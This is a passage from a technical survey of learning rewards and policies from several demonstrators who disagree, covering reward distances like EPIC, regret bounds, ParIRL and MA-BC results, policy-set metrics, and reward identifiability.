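Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for rewards that always agree, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. Under the assumptions above, the fast and careful demonstrators' rewards have a correlation of 0.61, so their distance is 0.44. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent description that may be easier to picture. EPIC is half the distance between the two standardised rewards after each is rescaled to length 1.

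Gleave and colleagues argue for checking a learned reward by comparing rewards directly, because behaviour alone can mislead. An error in the reward may stay hidden until the preferred option becomes unavailable, as with the delivery robot when building work ruled out B.

The choice of distance mattered in ParIRL's experiments too. When Kim and colleagues replaced EPIC with the squared difference between rewards, the quality of the policy set (measured by hypervolume, defined below) fell from 4.97 to 3.37 on a simulated running task and from 5.37 to 2.28 on another task. Using correlation without first putting the rewards in standard form did better than the squared difference, at 4.02 and 4.96. Correcting for scale therefore seems to matter more than correcting for shaping on the second task, while both corrections help on the running task.

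### What the regret bound guarantees

*Regret* is what a person loses, by the standards of their own reward, when they receive a policy trained on a different reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that if two rewards are close under EPIC, then each one's optimal policy does nearly as well as the other's, provided that the moves used to measure the distance include those that the policies actually make. Kim and colleagues build on this. Suppose a person's reward is the mixture $w_1\tilde r_1+w_2\tilde r_2$ of the two learned rewards, and the robot follows the best policy for a new reward $\tilde r$. Before a final simplification, their proof limits the person's regret to

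$$16\sum_{i=1}^{2}w_i\,\lVert\tilde r_i\rVert_2\,\Big(K\,d(\tilde r,\tilde r_i)+L\,\Delta\Big)$$

Here $\lVert\tilde r_i\rVert_2$ is the typical size of a demonstrator's reward, K is at least 2/(1 − γ), and L limits how sharply rewards can change between similar moves. Δ measures how far the new policy differs from the moves used to compute the distances. The regret limit falls as the new reward gets closer to the demonstrators' rewards.

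This bound applies only to people whose rewards are mixtures of the demonstrators' rewards with non-negative weights, so I think it supports much less than it may appear to. It covers a speed weight of 0.5, which is 0.4 of the fast demonstrator's reward plus 0.6 of the careful one's. A speed weight of 0.1 would require −0.4 of the fast reward and 1.4 of the careful one, and the proof doesn't cover negative weights.

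Even inside the range, the formula compares the new reward with the demonstrators' rewards, not with the person's own. If ParIRL finds the exact reward of the person with a speed weight of 0.5, their true regret is zero, but the weighted distance in the bound is 0.22. If it copies the careful demonstrator instead, the weighted distance is 0.18, so the bound is lower for the wrong reward. Whenever one demonstrator has more weight, copying that demonstrator minimizes the weighted distance. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues got unstable training when they used the weighted distance as the penalty. With target distances, hypervolume rose from 5.10 to 5.37 on one task and from 4.34 to 4.97 on another.

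The bound is also loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, nobody can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), whatever the robot does. The bound is below that only when the weighted distance is under 1/16.

Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC more generally because its guarantee covers only optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. They show that across all policies, EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, as they define it. (Adam Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, is a co-author.) Their STARC distances provide both bounds, but computing them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. Kim and colleagues say that any distance with a regret guarantee could replace EPIC in ParIRL, so this weakness seems fixable.

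### Three ways to score a policy set

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible returns a policy set matches or beats. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point with low returns to each policy's returns. If the reference point is (0, 0), the delivery robot's policies A (10, 2), B (7, 7) and C (1, 9) cover an area of 57. Without C the area is 55, and without B it is 27.

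Losing C therefore barely reduces the hypervolume, although C is the best policy for a quarter of all possible weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bias towards the central region. The result also depends on the reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. If we move the reference point to (1, 2), A and C contribute nothing, and B alone accounts for the full hypervolume of 30.

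*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better. Sort the n policies' returns on each objective j, write $F_j(i)$ for the i-th value, and then

$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(F_j(i)-F_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

The sparsity of A, B and C is 37. The sparsity of B and a near-copy with returns of (7.1, 6.9) is 0.02, but that pair is useless to anyone who wants A or C. Low sparsity therefore means little unless the hypervolume is also high.

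*Coverage* is closer to what users care about. A set covers a weighting if it contains a best policy for those weights, so A and B together cover every speed weight from 0.25 upwards. Hayes and colleagues add that a good set should be dense along the whole front, as well as evenly spread. *Expected utility* measures coverage by averaging the best available score for each weighting over all weightings. With evenly spread weights, the robot's expected utility is 7.81 with all three policies and 7.56 without C. An average like this can easily hide a neglected minority. It falls by only 0.25 here, but the whole loss falls on people with speed weights below 0.25, who can lose up to 2 points each.

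### How well ParIRL did

The demonstrators were programs that Kim and colleagues trained with PG-MORL, a multi-objective method that uses the true rewards. PG-MORL produced a set of policies, and ParIRL received recordings from two of them. The full set served as the "oracle", a stand-in for the best achievable result.

In MO-Car, a car moves along a line and trades speed against energy. MO-Swimmer, MO-Cheetah and MO-Ant have the same two objectives but involve simulated bodies with several joints, and in MO-AntXY the objectives are speed in two different directions. The strongest of the six competing methods overall was AIRL, which Kim and colleagues ran many times on different blends of the two sets of recordings. The hypervolumes, averaged over three runs, were:

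| Task | Oracle | AIRL on blended data | ParIRL | ParIRL with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Car | 6.06 | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| MO-Swimmer | 5.60 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| MO-Cheetah | 5.09 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 |
| MO-Ant | 6.30 | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 |
| MO-AntXY | 6.78 | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 |
| MO-Car, three objectives | 2.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 |

On the five tasks with two objectives, ParIRL with distillation averaged 9.8% below the oracle, while AIRL averaged 26.9% below. This is strong evidence that mixing rewards works better than mixing recordings. The gaps between policies also shrank. In MO-Car, sparsity was 0.67 for AIRL, 0.26 for ParIRL and 0.01 for ParIRL with distillation.

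Results varied across environments. On MO-Ant, even the distilled version was about a fifth below the oracle. On MO-Cheetah it beat the oracle, so the oracle isn't really an upper limit. Some of the improvement from distillation may just reflect a larger number of policies, because a network that accepts any weights can supply many more than the 12 or 22 it learned from, and adding a policy to a set never lowers its hypervolume. But the distillation method mattered too, since the diffusion model did about 6% better than a plain network that copied the same recordings.

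With three objectives, ParIRL needs three demonstrators, one for each objective, and before distillation it did no better than AIRL. Perhaps there were too few policies, since a trade-off between three objectives is a surface, which takes many more points to fill than a line. One of the competing methods had a lower sparsity than undistilled ParIRL on this task, but its hypervolume was only 1.54. Kim and colleagues explain that the competing methods' policies tended to shrink towards a region of poor performance, as in the example of the near-copies of B.

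They also tried ParIRL in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the simulator's own scripted drivers as demonstrators. A "comfort" driver went slowly and stayed in its lane, while a "sport" driver accelerated and often changed lanes to overtake. ParIRL produced several drivers in between. The closer a driver was to sport mode, the faster it went, the more energy it used and the more often it changed lanes, from zero times to two. One of the middle drivers kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once. Kim and colleagues describe sample drives here but don't score the policy set.

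### A shared reward vector

ParIRL learns one combined reward for each demonstrator, without separating speed from safety. *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ), which is designed to separate them. It builds on inverse soft-Q learning, a form of IRL in which a single learned function represents both the reward and the policy.

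MOIQ infers a reward vector for each demonstrator and penalises differences between the vectors, so that the demonstrators end up with nearly the same rewards for speed and safety and differ mainly in their weights. Yang and colleagues call this *reward consensus*. Some recordings are labelled with the demonstrator's weights, and a separate network predicts the weights for the rest. Yang and colleagues report that MOIQ is competitive when labels are few or noisy, and that it approaches the demonstrators' performance when every recording is labelled.

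A shared reward vector could in principle serve people outside the demonstrated range. Let $R_{\text{fast}}$ and $R_{\text{careful}}$ be the combined rewards of the demonstrators with speed weights of 0.8 and 0.3. If we know both weights, we can solve for the separate objectives:

$$r_{\text{speed}}=1.4\,R_{\text{fast}}-0.4\,R_{\text{careful}}\qquad r_{\text{safety}}=1.6\,R_{\text{careful}}-0.6\,R_{\text{fast}}$$

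With these we can build the reward for a speed weight of 0.1, and the robot would learn policy C. But the solution depends heavily on the labels. If somebody had labelled the fast demonstrator 0.7 instead of 0.8, the recovered "safety" reward would include a small penalty for speed. Without labels, the data fit just as well if we call the fast demonstrator's whole reward "speed" and the careful one's whole reward "safety". The solution also requires the two rewards to be on the same scale, which demonstrations don't determine. Errors can also grow when the target weight is outside the demonstrators' range. To get to 0.1 we multiply the careful reward by 1.4 and subtract 0.4 of the fast one, so errors in the two rewards can add up to 1.8 times their original size. Inside the range, the combined error is never larger than the larger of the two.

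Consensus also has a drawback when people disagree about what an objective *means*. One person may think a delivery was safe if the robot hit nobody, while another may also count every time it made someone jump aside. The penalty pushes both people towards one definition of safety, so their disagreement is lost unless it can be expressed as a difference in weights.

### Would a person with those weights choose that policy?

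Both systems offer policies that nobody demonstrated, but the usual scores don't show that each person gets the right one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this by training an agent that takes weights as input and comparing it with agents that ignore them. In a battle-arena game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored higher than the agent that used them on both hypervolume (1.33 against 0.37) and expected utility (2.31 against 1.69), so a user who relied on these scores would pick the agent they couldn't control.

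One proposed test of whether an objective's return rises with its weight is the rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the agent scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on its three objectives. In the game Snake, one objective scored −0.66, so users who gave it more weight tended to get less of it.

Kim and colleagues come closest to such a check with a measure they call *coherence*, the share of pairs of policies in which the one that does better on one objective does worse on the other. ParIRL scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and AIRL between 0.70 and 0.91. High coherence is good because it means few policies dominate one another, but the measure doesn't use the weights a user would type in. Kim and colleagues also remove policies that are out of order for their weights before they compute hypervolume and sparsity, so putting a policy in the wrong place doesn't worsen either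 score.

The weights in the distilled network need checking because ParIRL doesn't infer them. Kim and colleagues put the learned policies in order and give them evenly spaced labels. Suppose we do this with the delivery robot's ten rewards, labeling them from 1 for the fast demonstrator down to 0 for the careful one. A user who enters 0.67 gets B, the policy for a speed weight of 0.62, even though A is better by the user's own weights (7.3 against 7). A user who cares only about safety and enters 0 gets the policy of the careful demonstrator, whose speed weight was 0.3. These labels represent how much a user wants to resemble each demonstrator, although they look like weights on speed and safety.

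Kim and colleagues could have run a stricter test with the materials they had. PG-MORL gave them recordings for many different weights, and they trained ParIRL on only two of these sets. They could have given the network each of the other weights and scored the resulting policy by those same weights. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calculates expected utility this way, using the policy the agent runs for each weighting rather than the best one in the set. A good result would show that ParIRL can fill the gaps between programs that maximise weighted sums. People might not maximise weighted sums, so to test whether ParIRL can fill the gaps between them, we would have to hold back a third person's demonstrations, or let that person try the policy and say whether they like it.

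The CARLA test suggests how a person could fall outside the range even when their priorities seem moderate. The sport driver is fast and changes lanes, while the comfort driver is slow and doesn't. Speed and lane changes also go together in the drivers that ParIRL builds in between, so someone who likes to drive fast but hates changing lanes isn't between the two demonstrators. More rounds of ParIRL wouldn't help them, but recordings of one fast driver who stayed in lane might.

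## Copying conflicting demonstrators without learning a reward

A recording of a fast driver who stays in lane shows how that driver wants a car to behave, so it may seem unnecessary to infer a reward and then train a policy on it. The simpler alternative is to copy what each demonstrator does. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, by Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, presents Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), an algorithm for doing this with several demonstrators who disagree.

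*Behavioural cloning* turns imitation into ordinary prediction. Each recorded step is an example, with the state as the question and the action as the answer. The learner picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded steps. If the states are few enough to list, the solution is a table, and in each state the clone takes each action as often as the demonstrators did there. The recordings don't determine what the clone does in states they don't include. Cloning is *offline*, which means it learns from recordings alone, without a reward or practice at the task.

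### Pooling the recordings

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that a policy cloned from pooled demonstrations can stay well below the Pareto front however much data it gets. Their proof uses only one state and three actions. The first action earns a reward of (1, 0), the second earns (0, 1), and the third earns 5/6 on both objectives. One demonstrator always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Both demonstrators are Pareto-optimal, since no other action earns 1 on the objective each one favours. A clone trained on equal amounts of data from each takes the first action half the time and the second half the time, and never tries the third.

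With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy can collect at most 10 on either objective. The clone collects 5 on both, while a policy that always takes the third action collects 8.3 on both. The clone's shortfall on each objective is therefore 1/(3(1 − γ)), or 3.3 points. The demonstrators would still be Pareto-optimal if the third action earned any amount below 1 per step on both objectives, so the shortfall can be arbitrarily close to 5.

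When a task has many states, the clone mixes the two demonstrators' styles step by step. Its return may be halfway between theirs or lower, depending on how training weights the recordings. The delivery robot trained on pooled recordings of A and C ended up halfway. Even that is a poor result, because B does better on both objectives.

Some evidence suggests that mixing human demonstrators causes a similar loss in performance. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned two experienced and two inexperienced operators who had remotely controlled a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. An evenly mixed set of recordings needed 13% more demonstrations than the value of each group's recordings would predict. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, clones of the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time and clones of the inexperienced pair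 alone succeeded 52% of the time, so replacing half of the weaker recordings with better ones lowered the robot's success rate. The operators differed in skill and, as far as anyone knows, not in what they valued, but cloning conflicting demonstrations poses the same difficulty in either case.

Some datasets contain little conflict, though. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe how averaging can fail: a robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in several positions, and the average of those positions may not reach it. But they found little conflict of this kind in the standard simulated benchmarks, where a plain clone that outputs one action per state remained competitive.

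### Cloning each person separately

Separate clones avoid the conflict but need a lot of data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies cloning a single demonstrator in an H-step task with |S| states. With N recorded runs, the clone's expected loss is at most about |S|H²/N. The number of states matters because the clone has to see each one to know what to do there. The loss grows with the square of H because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake, and the clone may lose all the reward it would have earned after that mistake. In the worst case, no method that lacks knowledge of how the environment responds to actions does better, even if it can ask the demonstrator questions along the way.

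If ten people each demonstrate a task with 1,000 states, each of them has to provide enough recordings to cover the states that matter. Much of this effort may be wasted, because people who disagree about how fast to pass a pedestrian probably all stop at closed doors.

### How Pareto-optimal policies are related

MA-BC is inspired by the geometry of returns. Each policy's return is a point with one coordinate per objective. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proved that the points for all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, form a convex set. Researchers had believed for over a decade that the shape was irregular. The set is a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and each corner is the return of a policy with no randomness. For the delivery robot, A, B and C are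 corners, and the Pareto front consists of the straight edges from A to B and from B to C.

Two corners at opposite ends of an edge are *neighbours*. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, showed that neighbouring policies almost always differ in only one state. Here, "almost always" means that if we drew the rewards and the environment's responses at random, the chance of an exception would be zero. But researchers don't draw their test problems at random. Grid worlds with round-number rewards often contain ties, and in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found neighbours that differ in several states.

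They prove a version that survives ties. If two neighbouring policies differ in k states, a chain of k changes leads from one to the other, each change affects a single state, and every policy along the way is Pareto-optimal. The argument is short:

1. Neighbours share a set of weights under which both are best. For A and B this is a speed weight of 0.625, where both score 7.
2. Under fixed weights the task has a single reward, and a policy that takes a best action in every state is itself best.
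3. Both neighbours' actions are therefore best in every state, so a policy can take A's action in some states and B's in others without losing anything.
4. Start from A and switch one state at a time to B's action.

If A and B differ in four corridors, all 16 ways of combining their actions are Pareto-optimal, and the chain passes through five of them, including A and B. An earlier algorithm, in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017), also searched by changing the policy in one state at a time, but it required only that no policy be worse than the one before it.

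By the same argument, pooling demonstrators is harmless when they are all optimal for the same weight. A and B are both optimal at a speed weight of 0.625, so a clone of the two takes a best action for that weight in every state and stays on the front. A and C share no such weight, because B scores higher than both at any weight where they tie.

The theorem gives MA-BC limited support because it doesn't limit the length of the chain, so two demonstrators may be many corners apart. In the one-state proof above, both demonstrators are Pareto-optimal, yet they agree on nothing. How much real demonstrators have in common is an empirical question.

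### Splitting the differences

MA-BC starts with recordings labelled by demonstrator and has three steps:

1. Mark a state as disputed if the recordings show two demonstrators taking different actions in it.
2. Pool everyone's recordings from all the other states.
3. For each demonstrator, clone the pool together with that person's own recordings.

Each clone copies its own demonstrator in states that demonstrator visited. It copies the other demonstrators in undisputed states that its own didn't visit, and acts at random in states that nobody visited.

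A weakness of this method is that it can't detect a conflict in a state that only one demonstrator has visited. If the recordings show the fast demonstrator crossing a playground at full speed, and the careful demonstrator has never been there, the careful demonstrator's clone will also cross it at full speed. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues observed this problem in Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. With five recorded runs per demonstrator, the clone of the time-saving demonstrator borrowed actions in four places that led it away from the nearest treasure. With 50 runs each, the time-saving demonstrator had visited more of the map, which revealed the conflicts, and the errors almost vanished. This is reassuring if everyone provides plenty of data, but people with few recordings will get other people's habits in situations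 where their own are unknown.

### How much data sharing saves

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call a policy ε-approximately Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves every objective by at least ε and at least one objective by strictly more than ε. This is a lenient standard. With ε at 0.5, a delivery policy with returns of (9.8, 0) would pass, because no policy is more than 0.2 faster, even though A is slightly faster and two points safer. Their proof gives a stronger result, which is that each clone's average return is within ε of its own demonstrator's on every objective. For demonstrator ℓ, the guaranteed ε is

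$$\varepsilon_\ell=\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_\ell\,\frac{M}{N}+\frac{K}{N_\ell}\right)$$

where K is the number of states in which the demonstrators' policies differ, M is the number in which they all agree, N is the total number of recorded steps, $N_\ell$ is the number from this demonstrator, and e is about 2.718. $C_\ell$ measures overlap. It is 1 if everyone visits the agreed states equally often.

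Suppose the task has 1,000 states, of which 20 are disputed. Let γ be 0.9, so that returns go up to 10, and let the tolerance be one point. If everyone contributes equally and $C_\ell$ is 1, the bound requires this many recorded steps from each person:

| Demonstrators | Separate clones | MA-BC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36,800 | 18,800 |
| 10 | 36,800 | 4,300 |
| 50 | 36,800 | 1,500 |

Two people save about half, nearly the most that two could. Larger groups save much more, because only one person needs to cover each of the 980 agreed states. Each person still has to cover the 20 disputed states alone, so the requirement can't fall below about 740 steps.

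The last row is optimistic, since 50 people would probably disagree in more states than two would. MA-BC also stops sharing data for a state as soon as any two recordings conflict there. If 49 people brake at a crossing and one accelerates, even by mistake, MA-BC can no longer share data among the 49 there.

The bound also depends on how much the demonstrators overlap, through $C_\ell$. This is the largest ratio, over all agreed states, between how often this demonstrator visits a state and how often it appears in the pooled recordings. If two people contribute equally and one spends 1% of the time in a loading bay that the other never enters, the bay makes up 0.5% of the pooled recordings. $C_\ell$ is then at least 2, and the bound is no better than for separate clones. This is too pessimistic if the bay is the only such place. Because the proof adds up errors state by state, stopping before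 its last simplification lets us replace the largest ratio with the average one.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that when the overlap is poor throughout, no offline method that returns one policy per demonstrator can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Their hardest case has one area that both demonstrators visit and a private area for each. Every area contains rare states with one correct action, which earns a reward and leads to another random state in the same area. A wrong action ends all further rewards. If a rare state is missing from the recordings, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time, and it faces this risk at every step. Both people's recordings help in the common area, but only a person's own recordings help in their private area, which gives the same two terms as in the formula.

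### Tests on simulated tasks

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared MA-BC with pooled and separate cloning on three tasks with states that can be listed. The tasks were Deep Sea Treasure, Resource Gathering, where an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies, and a new task called the Slippery Y-Maze. In the maze, the agent climbs a stem of 20 squares and turns one way for gold or the other way for a gem. Every action in the stem carries a 10% chance of falling off, so an agent that starts at the bottom and goes straight up gets through only about one time in eight. Both demonstrators go straight up, then turn in different directions at the fork. A pooled clone goes back and forth at the fork and keeps risking a fall.

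Each demonstrator was a program that pursued a single objective. Over 100 trials per task, the pooled clones never reached the Pareto front, the separate clones reached it slowly, and MA-BC reached it with less data. In Deep Sea Treasure, the pooled clone acted at random in every state where the demonstrators disagreed. The nearest Pareto-optimal policy acted at random in only one of those states, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

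These tests favoured sharing because every run began in a random state, so the demonstrators often crossed paths. When more runs began from one fixed place, MA-BC's advantage shrank in both tasks where the researchers tried this. The advantage may therefore be smaller for applications such as delivery robots, which usually start from a depot.

The score also doesn't measure whether a clone makes the same trade-off as the person it copies, which matters for pluralism. The score is the largest margin by which some point on the Pareto front beats the clone on every objective at once, so a clone of the careful demonstrator that drove exactly like the fast one would get a perfect score.

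The fourth test used a simulated drone with one agile and one energy-saving demonstrator. The drone's state is 12 continuous numbers, so two recordings practically never contain the same state, and MA-BC can't require an exact match. To learn from one demonstrator, it borrows a step from the other if that step starts close enough to one of the first's own and the two actions are suitably similar. A generous definition of "close" worked best when data were scarce, and a strict one when they were plentiful. This version has no guarantees. Errors from borrowing don't correct themselves as they do in a grid, and the similarity rule used the demonstrators' true controllers, which a real learner wouldn't have.

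### When nobody knows who made which recording

MA-BC can also work without labels if the recordings are whole runs. It links two disputed actions whenever they occur in the same run, because one person must have taken both. Each cluster of linked actions then belongs to one demonstrator. In the playground example, a run that speeds through both the playground and the lobby links those two choices.

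This requires all demonstrators to take different actions in every disputed state. Two demonstrators always do, because a disputed state is one where they act differently. With three demonstrators and a choice between braking and not braking, at least two must agree, and their clusters can merge. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues leave it open. For a large population, somebody will probably have to keep a record of who gave each demonstration.

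### What a reward would add

The guarantee of Pareto optimality holds only if the demonstrators are Pareto-optimal. If they aren't, the clones will still closely imitate them, including their faults. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points to recordings of electric-car drivers, whose skill varies widely, and warns that treating all such people as experts can make a system unsafe. Cloning can't distinguish a driver who is slow out of caution from one who is slow out of clumsiness. A reward can help, but only if the learner has some other reason to believe caution is a goal.

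MA-BC also produces no policy for a new weighting. Given recordings of A and C, it returns only copies of A and C, so a user who would prefer B has no way to ask for it. ParIRL's learned rewards are meant to fill this gap. Li and colleagues search the front through the one-state changes described in the chain theorem, but they know the rewards. Without the rewards, a learner trying to reach B this way can't check whether a changed policy is still Pareto-optimal, as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues acknowledge.

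For the same reason, MA-BC can identify the situations in which people disagree, but not why they disagree or how much it matters to them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, advises against using cloning to judge whether a change would make people better off. A list of the disagreements could still be useful, because people who have to share one robot might find it easier to discuss 20 concrete situations than a set of weights.

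*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a cloned policy can behave meaninglessly in a new environment, whereas a learner with a reward can make a new plan. That plan may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be accurate in another, even if the two respond to actions in nearly the same way. Demonstrations in more than one environment reduce this risk, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. A clone can copy what people did in both, but a reward that fits both is more likely to be right in a third.

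## Separating what people want from how much they care about others

Observing a person in a second environment can help a learner find the right reward, and so can observing them with different partners. A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may want the dish finished, or may want that colleague to do well. Watching the same cook work with somebody else helps distinguish these motives. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses this idea to infer a person's own rewards together with the weight they give to other people's. Even with unlimited recordings, how well any such method can work depends on how much people's behaviour reveals about their motives.

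### What one environment leaves open

A reward is *identifiable* if no different reward would explain the same behaviour equally well. Rewards usually aren't identifiable, mainly because of potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing behaviour. For example, if turning left in the lobby takes a delivery person to a yard, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, we can add 9 points to their reward for turning left and subtract 10 from their reward for the next step, which they take from the yard. Discounting reduces the 10 to 9, so the two changes cancel.

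Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. Their demonstrator chooses somewhat randomly, and better actions are exponentially more likely. Take any such policy π, and let v be any function that gives each state a number. Then exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v the long-run value of each state:

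$$r(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here β measures how consistently the demonstrator picks better actions, and P gives the probability of each next state. Since v can be anything, one number per state remains free. For example, a task with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 unknown rewards, but the policy contains only 4,000 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one.

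The randomness is useful because someone who takes the best action 90% of the time shows how much better it is than the alternatives, whereas always taking it would show only that it is the best.

Suppose building work changes the layout so that turning left leads to a corridor. The altered reward still gives 9 points for the turn but no longer deducts them afterwards, so it predicts more left turns than the original reward does. A few recordings from the new layout would show which reward is wrong. Recordings of a more impatient demonstrator in the old layout would also help. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later deduction counts for only 8 points against the 9 gained, so the altered reward again predicts more left turns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

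Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a test for "sufficiently different". For each action a, let $P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. Two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

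where |S| is the number of states and m the number of actions. The left half of the matrix describes every change that shaping can make in the first environment, and the right half does the same for the second. The rank reaches this value only if the two environments have no shaping in common apart from adding a constant to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failure in the same way: if one potential in the first environment and another in the second alter the reward identically, the data can't separate the altered reward from the original. When only the discount factors differ, the available actions also need to have sufficiently varied effects.

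We can't infer some preferences from behavior, no matter how many people we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or customer demand. A delivery person may love or hate rain, but nothing they do affects it, so we can't infer their preference from their choices. This matters only once they can choose which days to deliver. The remedy is to assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features.

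These theorems also assume that we know the demonstrators' policies exactly, but recordings only give estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where relying on estimates can fail badly. It has two states, which we can picture as rooms, and the demonstrators earn a point for every step they spend in the second room. In one environment, their actions have no effect on where they go next. In the other, a single action has a tiny effect. The two environments together pass the rank test, yet the opposite reward, which penalises the second room, also makes both demonstrators look almost optimal, because they had hardly any way to act on their preference. In a third environment, where people can choose to leave the second room, a robot trained on the opposite reward leaves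 too often and does badly on the demonstrators' own reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between their sets of possible shapings. The more the environments differ, the less a small error in the estimated policies can distort the result.

### Objectives that fit equally well

Suppose that we overcome all this and learn every person's combined reward exactly. We still don't know the separate objectives. Let **r** be the reward vector and **w** a person's weights, and take any invertible matrix A. Replace the rewards with A**r** and the weights with $A^{-\top}\mathbf{w}$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The person's combined reward is then

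$$(A^{-\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}(A\mathbf{r})=\mathbf{w}^{\top}A^{-1}A\,\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

Nothing has changed for anyone in any situation, so more environments can't help. A shared reward vector like the one in MOIQ can't help either, unless somebody labels the weights, because the same matrix works for everyone.

Different objectives can fit the same demonstrations even when the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The fast and careful demonstrators from before had speed weights of 0.8 and 0.3. We could replace speed and safety with "haste", which is 90% speed and 10% safety, and "caution", which is 10% speed and 90% safety. If the fast demonstrator has a weight of 0.875 on haste and the careful one has 0.25, with the rest on caution, both combined rewards are the same as before. But a user who wants speed to count for nothing can't express that with the new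 objectives, because even caution is 10% speed. Similarly, if the objectives were moral values, a learned objective could mix fairness with loyalty and still fit every recording perfectly.

Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, use a standard statistical tool that can narrow the choice. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative numbers by multiplying two smaller ones, also non-negative. For a set of demonstrators, the large table R would have a row for each person's combined reward and a column for each state and action. The factorisation is then

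$$R\approx WH$$

where each row of W holds one person's weights and each row of H holds one objective. Objectives can add up but never cancel, which rules out every matrix A that would make a weight or a reward negative.

Haste and caution pass this test whenever the rewards for speed and safety are non-negative. Only a more extreme demonstrator would rule them out. Someone who cares only about speed would need a weight of 1.125 on haste and −0.125 on caution, and the factorisation does not allow negative weights. Ruling out errors in the other direction, such as an objective of speed *minus* a little safety, requires situations in which only safety is at stake. The factorisation is therefore certain to recover the true objectives, up to their order and scale, if each objective has both a person who cares only about it and a situation that involves only it. Few groups are likely to include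 people who each care about a single objective.

*Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that the factorisation is never unique when every number in the table is positive. This is awkward for IRL because adding a constant to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so whether the table contains any zeros is partly up to the researcher. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method that estimates rewards and weights together, with constraints on the weights. It reports appropriate estimates on basic benchmark problems, but haste and caution also satisfy the usual constraints on weights.

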